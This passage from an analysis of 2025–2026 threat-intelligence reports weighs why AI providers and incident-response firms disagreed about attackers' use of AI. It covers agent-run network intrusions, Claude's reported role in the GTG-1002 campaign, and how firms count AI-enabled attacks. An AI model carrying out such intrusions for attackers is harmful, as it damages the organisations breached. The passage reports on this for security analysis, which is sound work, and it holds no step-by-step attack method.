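### Different vantage points

The two sides can observe different things, which explains much of the gap between their accounts over 2025. If this explanation is right, the accounts should agree where both sides have good evidence and differ most where only one does.

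The two pictures mostly conflict, although employers and AI providers give similar accounts of the North Korean job applicants, whose schemes leave plenty of evidence with both. The pictures differ most on malware development, which happens on attackers' machines, where providers can observe it and responders usually can't. Sophos cites another example from outside the providers' logs, in which leaked chats from the ransomware group The Gentlemen confirmed that its members used AI to generate scripts. An investigator who found one of those scripts on a victim's server would probably have had no way to tell that AI had generated it.

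Google has both kinds of evidence, which makes it a useful check on whether the two pictures conflict. In the same period, it reported that attackers were using AI more and denied that AI was the direct cause of that year's breaches. It would be unlikely to hold both positions if they contradicted each other.

The difference in what Anthropic and the response firms can see explains less about agents that work inside victims' networks. Anthropic could see Claude doing that work but found little of it before March 2026. The difference also can't explain why response firms began to report agent-run intrusions in 2026, since the firms were still working mainly from victims' systems and attackers' infrastructure.

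### Exaggeration by providers

Anthropic had reasons to make GTG-1002 sound impressive, and it published nothing that outsiders could use to check the 80–90% figure. Without naming specific research, Sophos complained more generally that some widely publicised work on attackers' use of AI was "deeply flawed" and that other work overstated AI's importance in attacks.

Exaggeration is a poor explanation for the whole gap. If Anthropic wanted to make AI attacks seem common, it had little reason to publish that only 6.5% of the accounts it selected used Claude for lateral movement. CrowdStrike later found evidence in attackers' own files of four campaigns in which agents used Claude to break into organisations. Those campaigns took place in 2026, when models were more capable, so they don't confirm what Claude did in September 2025. But they make it much harder to argue that Anthropic made up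 the method.

If providers exaggerated, they most likely understated how much people contributed and overstated how representative a single case was. Response firms have similar incentives. CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks it described, and its headline misstated what its 89% figure measured.

### Slow or blind responders

Response firms publish slowly. Sophos's report came out almost four months after its last case, and Mandiant counts an intrusion in the year someone discovers it. If this delay were the main reason for the gap, later reports should contain agent-run intrusions that started in 2025. No response firm seems to have reported re-examining a 2025 case and finding an agent in it, although it's unclear how many have looked.

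Some responders probably investigated AI-assisted attacks without recognising them. According to Sophos, an attacker using commercial AI tools compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries in five weeks. Each victim's investigator would probably have seen one compromised firewall, which is a common problem. Only someone comparing many victims would see the pace and scale that might suggest AI.

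Counting rules can also hide the use of agents. Until 2026, CrowdStrike's threat-hunting report covered only intrusions in which a person was at the keyboard, according to SiliconANGLE. An analyst who recognised an agent as automation might have left the case out, and one who mistook it for a person would have counted it as human. Either way, the published total would not show that an agent was involved.

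Responders did detect some uses of AI, though. In 2025, Mandiant found the prompt inside QUIETVAULT, and Unit 42 traced an insider's requests to a company's AI assistant. In 2026, Mandiant was encountering ARTEX about a month after its release. Responders seem to detect AI use well when it leaves a distinctive trace or when many attackers use the same software, and poorly when a model only writes something that a person could have written.

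### Real change during 2026

Sophos provides the most useful evidence here because it had been so sceptical about 2025. In the company's July 2026 press release, *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities*, chief technology officer John Peterson says Sophos had for the first time observed attackers actively using AI as "an operational force multiplier". He adds that the tools and techniques were familiar but the attacker developed and tested them much faster.

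The press release overgeneralizes when it says that attackers in general are cutting their work from weeks to days, because Sophos's only direct evidence for that saving is the STAC6994 laboratory. One lucky find in May also can't show that AI use had increased since October, when Sophos's yearly sample ended, because a similar laboratory could have been running on a rented server for months without Sophos knowing.

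Other evidence for real change doesn't depend on a single discovery. Guru and colleagues noticed more users with low or moderate skills using Claude for live operations in the second half of their study, from about September 2025 to March 2026. None of the AI cases in Unit 42's February 2026 report involved an agent breaking in on its own, but by November Dekel and Fakterman had described several campaigns in which attackers used agents for intrusions. ARTEX became publicly available only in late July, and several companies with different customers encountered it within months.

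Better detection probably explains part of the increase, but it can't explain attacks that used software that didn't exist the year before. **Responders' reports on 2025 were probably broadly right about how rare agent-run intrusions were, but they were out of date on that point by autumn 2026.** A real rise in these intrusions can't explain everything, since GTG-1002 and GTG-2002 both took place in 2025, but two campaigns are to be expected when a new method is starting to spread.

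### The disagreement among response firms

The sharpest disagreement about 2025 is among response firms, which all work mainly from their clients' systems. In the same week of February 2026, CrowdStrike announced that "AI is accelerating the adversary", while Sophos said it had found no evidence of a major AI-driven transformation in attackers' behaviour. IBM said AI had dramatically increased the speed and scale of attacks. Mandiant attributed most intrusions to human and systemic failures.

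Geography is unlikely to be the main reason. Unit 42's incidents came from 50 countries, according to Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), and Sophos's came from about 70 countries and territories. The size and type of customer may matter more, because Sophos works mostly with small organisations, and common criminal methods are often enough to breach them.

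Much of the disagreement comes from what the firms count. The ransomware brand Akira appeared in about 23% of the ransomware incidents in Sophos's data. If an analyst proved that the criminals behind Akira had once used a chatbot to write a script, Sophos would add one proven use of AI. Under the method CrowdStrike seems to use, Akira would become an AI-enabled adversary, and all its attacks would count as attacks by an AI-enabled group. The same evidence could therefore lead one firm to report almost no use of AI and the other to report that AI-enabled groups carried out nearly a quarter of ransomware incidents.

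The firms also differ in how readily they infer AI use from attackers' speed. In its press release, CrowdStrike inferred AI use from breakout times, while Sophos did not link attackers' faster moves on Active Directory to AI. Digitalisation World describes Unit 42's similar finding as a sign that AI may be contributing, which is about as much as such figures can support.

Views differ even within Unit 42. Piazza played down the impact of AI campaigns so far, while his colleague Richard Emerson put more weight on attackers' growing sophistication. Both had access to the company's research, so they seem to disagree mainly about how much a few advanced cases matter.

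The firms largely agree on attackers' methods. CrowdStrike, Sophos, IBM and Unit 42 all describe AI as improving familiar attacks, and Anthropic reported no attack that depended on an entirely new technique. The firms' reports leave in dispute how much AI increased the speed and number of those attacks in 2025. To narrow that down, CrowdStrike would need to publish how many of the attacks behind its 89% figure contained direct evidence of AI, and Sophos how many of its 661 cases involved groups already known to use it.
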